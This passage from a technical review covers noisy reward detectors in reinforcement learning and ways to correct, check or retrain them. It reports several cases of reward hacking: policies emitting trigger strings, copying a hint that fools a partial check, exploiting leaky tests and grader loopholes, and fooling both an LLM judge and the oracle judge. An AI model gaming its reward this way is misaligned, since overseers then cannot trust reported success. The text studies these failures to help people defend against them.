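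Gupta and Joshi report a larger gain from Cai and colleagues' forward correction when the detector rejected correct answers in certain formats. The model trained with the correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it. With natural errors, the corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over a plain rule-based reward.

### Errors that depend on the question or the attempt

These corrections use the same pair of error rates for every attempt. If the estimated *J* is positive, an accepted attempt therefore always gets a higher reward than a rejected one after the correction, even when the detector has judged both wrongly. For example, if the answer key is wrong, a wrong answer that matches it still gets a higher reward than the right answer.

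Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rates and tested it on training data in which half of the answer keys were wrong. It did not consistently beat plain GRPO. The forward correction and four other modified algorithms scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct keys. On the database-query tasks with natural labeling errors, models trained with the forward correction were 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than models trained on corrected labels.

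Exploitable false positives cause the same problem. Suppose the detector above reports success whenever the robot arm hides the object from the camera. After the correction, hiding the object receives a reward of 1.12 every time, while a real success receives 1 on average, so training still favors hiding the object.

Measuring a separate error rate for each question would help with wrong answer keys, but it requires correct verdicts on each question, and with those verdicts it is simpler to fix the key.

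### Using correct verdicts during training

Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty detector with an error-free one on some training steps. With the near-miss and "Certainly" detectors, which had led to plateaus, doing this on one step in ten mostly solved the problem, though the policies learned more slowly. With the "python" detector, one step in ten only delayed the collapse, and preventing it required the error-free detector on half the steps.

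Checking one step in ten requires 12,800 correct verdicts over a whole training run, and checking one in two requires 64,000. Collecting that many is easy for arithmetic but unrealistic if a person has to watch a robot.

In most cases, the policies kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so both detectors accepted the answer. The faulty detector then contributed nothing to learning because it accepted every answer, and the policy improved only through the correct steps. An engineer who kept using that detector to monitor the finished policy would see perfect scores whatever the policy did.

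Moya and colleagues use correct verdicts differently. A reviewer checks some of the accepted attempts, and the algorithm calculates which policy change would make the failures among them less likely. It removes any part of this change that would affect the acceptance rate and adds the rest to the normal update. If the detector has no false negatives, it accepts every real success, and all other accepted attempts are false positives. Making false positives rarer without changing the acceptance rate must therefore make successes more common.

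One test of this correction used a task where a small language model had to replace a sequence of digits. The detector checked only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a hint with those two correct and the rest wrong, so copying the hint earned the reward. With plain GRPO, the detector accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% of answers were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the reviewer checked every accepted answer, and 95.2% when the reviewer checked a quarter of them.

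Checking a quarter probably worked so well because all the copied answers had the same flaw, so learning to avoid some meant avoiding the rest. False positives with more varied flaws might need more checking. If the detector rejects some correct attempts, the correction could also lower the true success rate by making those attempts less common.

### Repairing or retraining the detector

Some errors are easier to fix in the detector itself. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 leakiest sets of unit tests in Zhang's experiment would remove about half of the reward given to wrong programs. In another study they describe, closing loopholes in the graders for AI agents cut the share of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success.

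Developers can train a learned detector on its own mistakes. A person checks attempts that the detector accepted, and the failures among them become new negative examples. Singh and colleagues did something similar for robots in the 2019 follow-up to VICE. Labels on the policy's own attempts are particularly useful because they cover failures that no developer foresaw.

In a recent test described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers found short strings that made a language-model judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned it to reject them. The average number of false positives in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses caused by false positives happened again. But a new search found other strings that the fine-tuned judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, so one round of retraining may not be enough if the policy keeps exploring.

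Retraining can also create false negatives. If the new examples from the current policy are all failures, the detector may learn to reject anything that looks like that policy's work, as happened with GAIL. The training set should also include the policy's confirmed successes, especially any the detector rejected. After retraining, the old error rates no longer apply, so the engineer needs a new sample of checked attempts that the detector has not trained on.

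Higher detector accuracy on a fixed test doesn't guarantee a better policy. The trained verifier xVerify was far more accurate than the rule-based Math-Verify, but Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points.

### Warning signs

The clearest sign of exploitable false positives is a rising detector reward with a flat or falling oracle reward. If the error rates on a task stay fixed and *J* is positive, both rewards must move in the same direction, because *q* = FPR + *J* × *s*, so a clear divergence means the error rates have changed. Agrawal (2026) gives an example with a process reward model, which scores individual steps of reasoning. When a language model was trained directly on those scores, they kept rising while the share of its final answers judged correct stayed flat. Using the process scores only when every answer in a group was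 wrong reduced the problem.

Similar averages don't prove that a detector is accurate. The difference between the two rewards is

$$q - s = \text{FPR} \times (1-s) - \text{FNR} \times s$$

which is the share of attempts that are false positives minus the share that are false negatives. With an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 10%, it is zero when a third of attempts succeed, although 6.7% of all verdicts are wrong. Reviewers therefore have to look at individual attempts as well as averages.

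| What the engineer sees | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Detector reward rises, oracle reward stays flat or falls | The policy is exploiting false positives |
| Detector reward stays low, and reviewers judge many rejected attempts correct | False negatives are holding back learning |
| Detector reward stays low, and reviewers agree with the rejections | The task is too hard for the policy |
| The detector accepts nearly everything, but reviewers find many failures | The detector no longer separates success from failure |

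An early check can miss a problem that appears later in training. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, the outcome depended on what share of the accepted attempts were failures at the start. When the share was 10%, true success kept rising. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Rad and colleagues' advice to estimate *J* early is therefore sensible, but one estimate is not enough. In the near-miss experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the false positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps, so checks every few hundred steps would have come too late.

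Frequent checks can use fairly small samples if they only need to catch large changes. With 100 accepted attempts per check, a fall in precision from 95% to 80% would usually be noticeable, but a fall to 90% could easily be due to chance.

If the oracle reward also comes from a language model, the policy may learn to fool both the detector and the oracle. Gupta and Joshi describe policies trained with reasoning models as judges, whose outputs also fooled the stronger judge meant to measure their true quality. The two rewards then rise together, and only a person or an exact check can reveal the problem.
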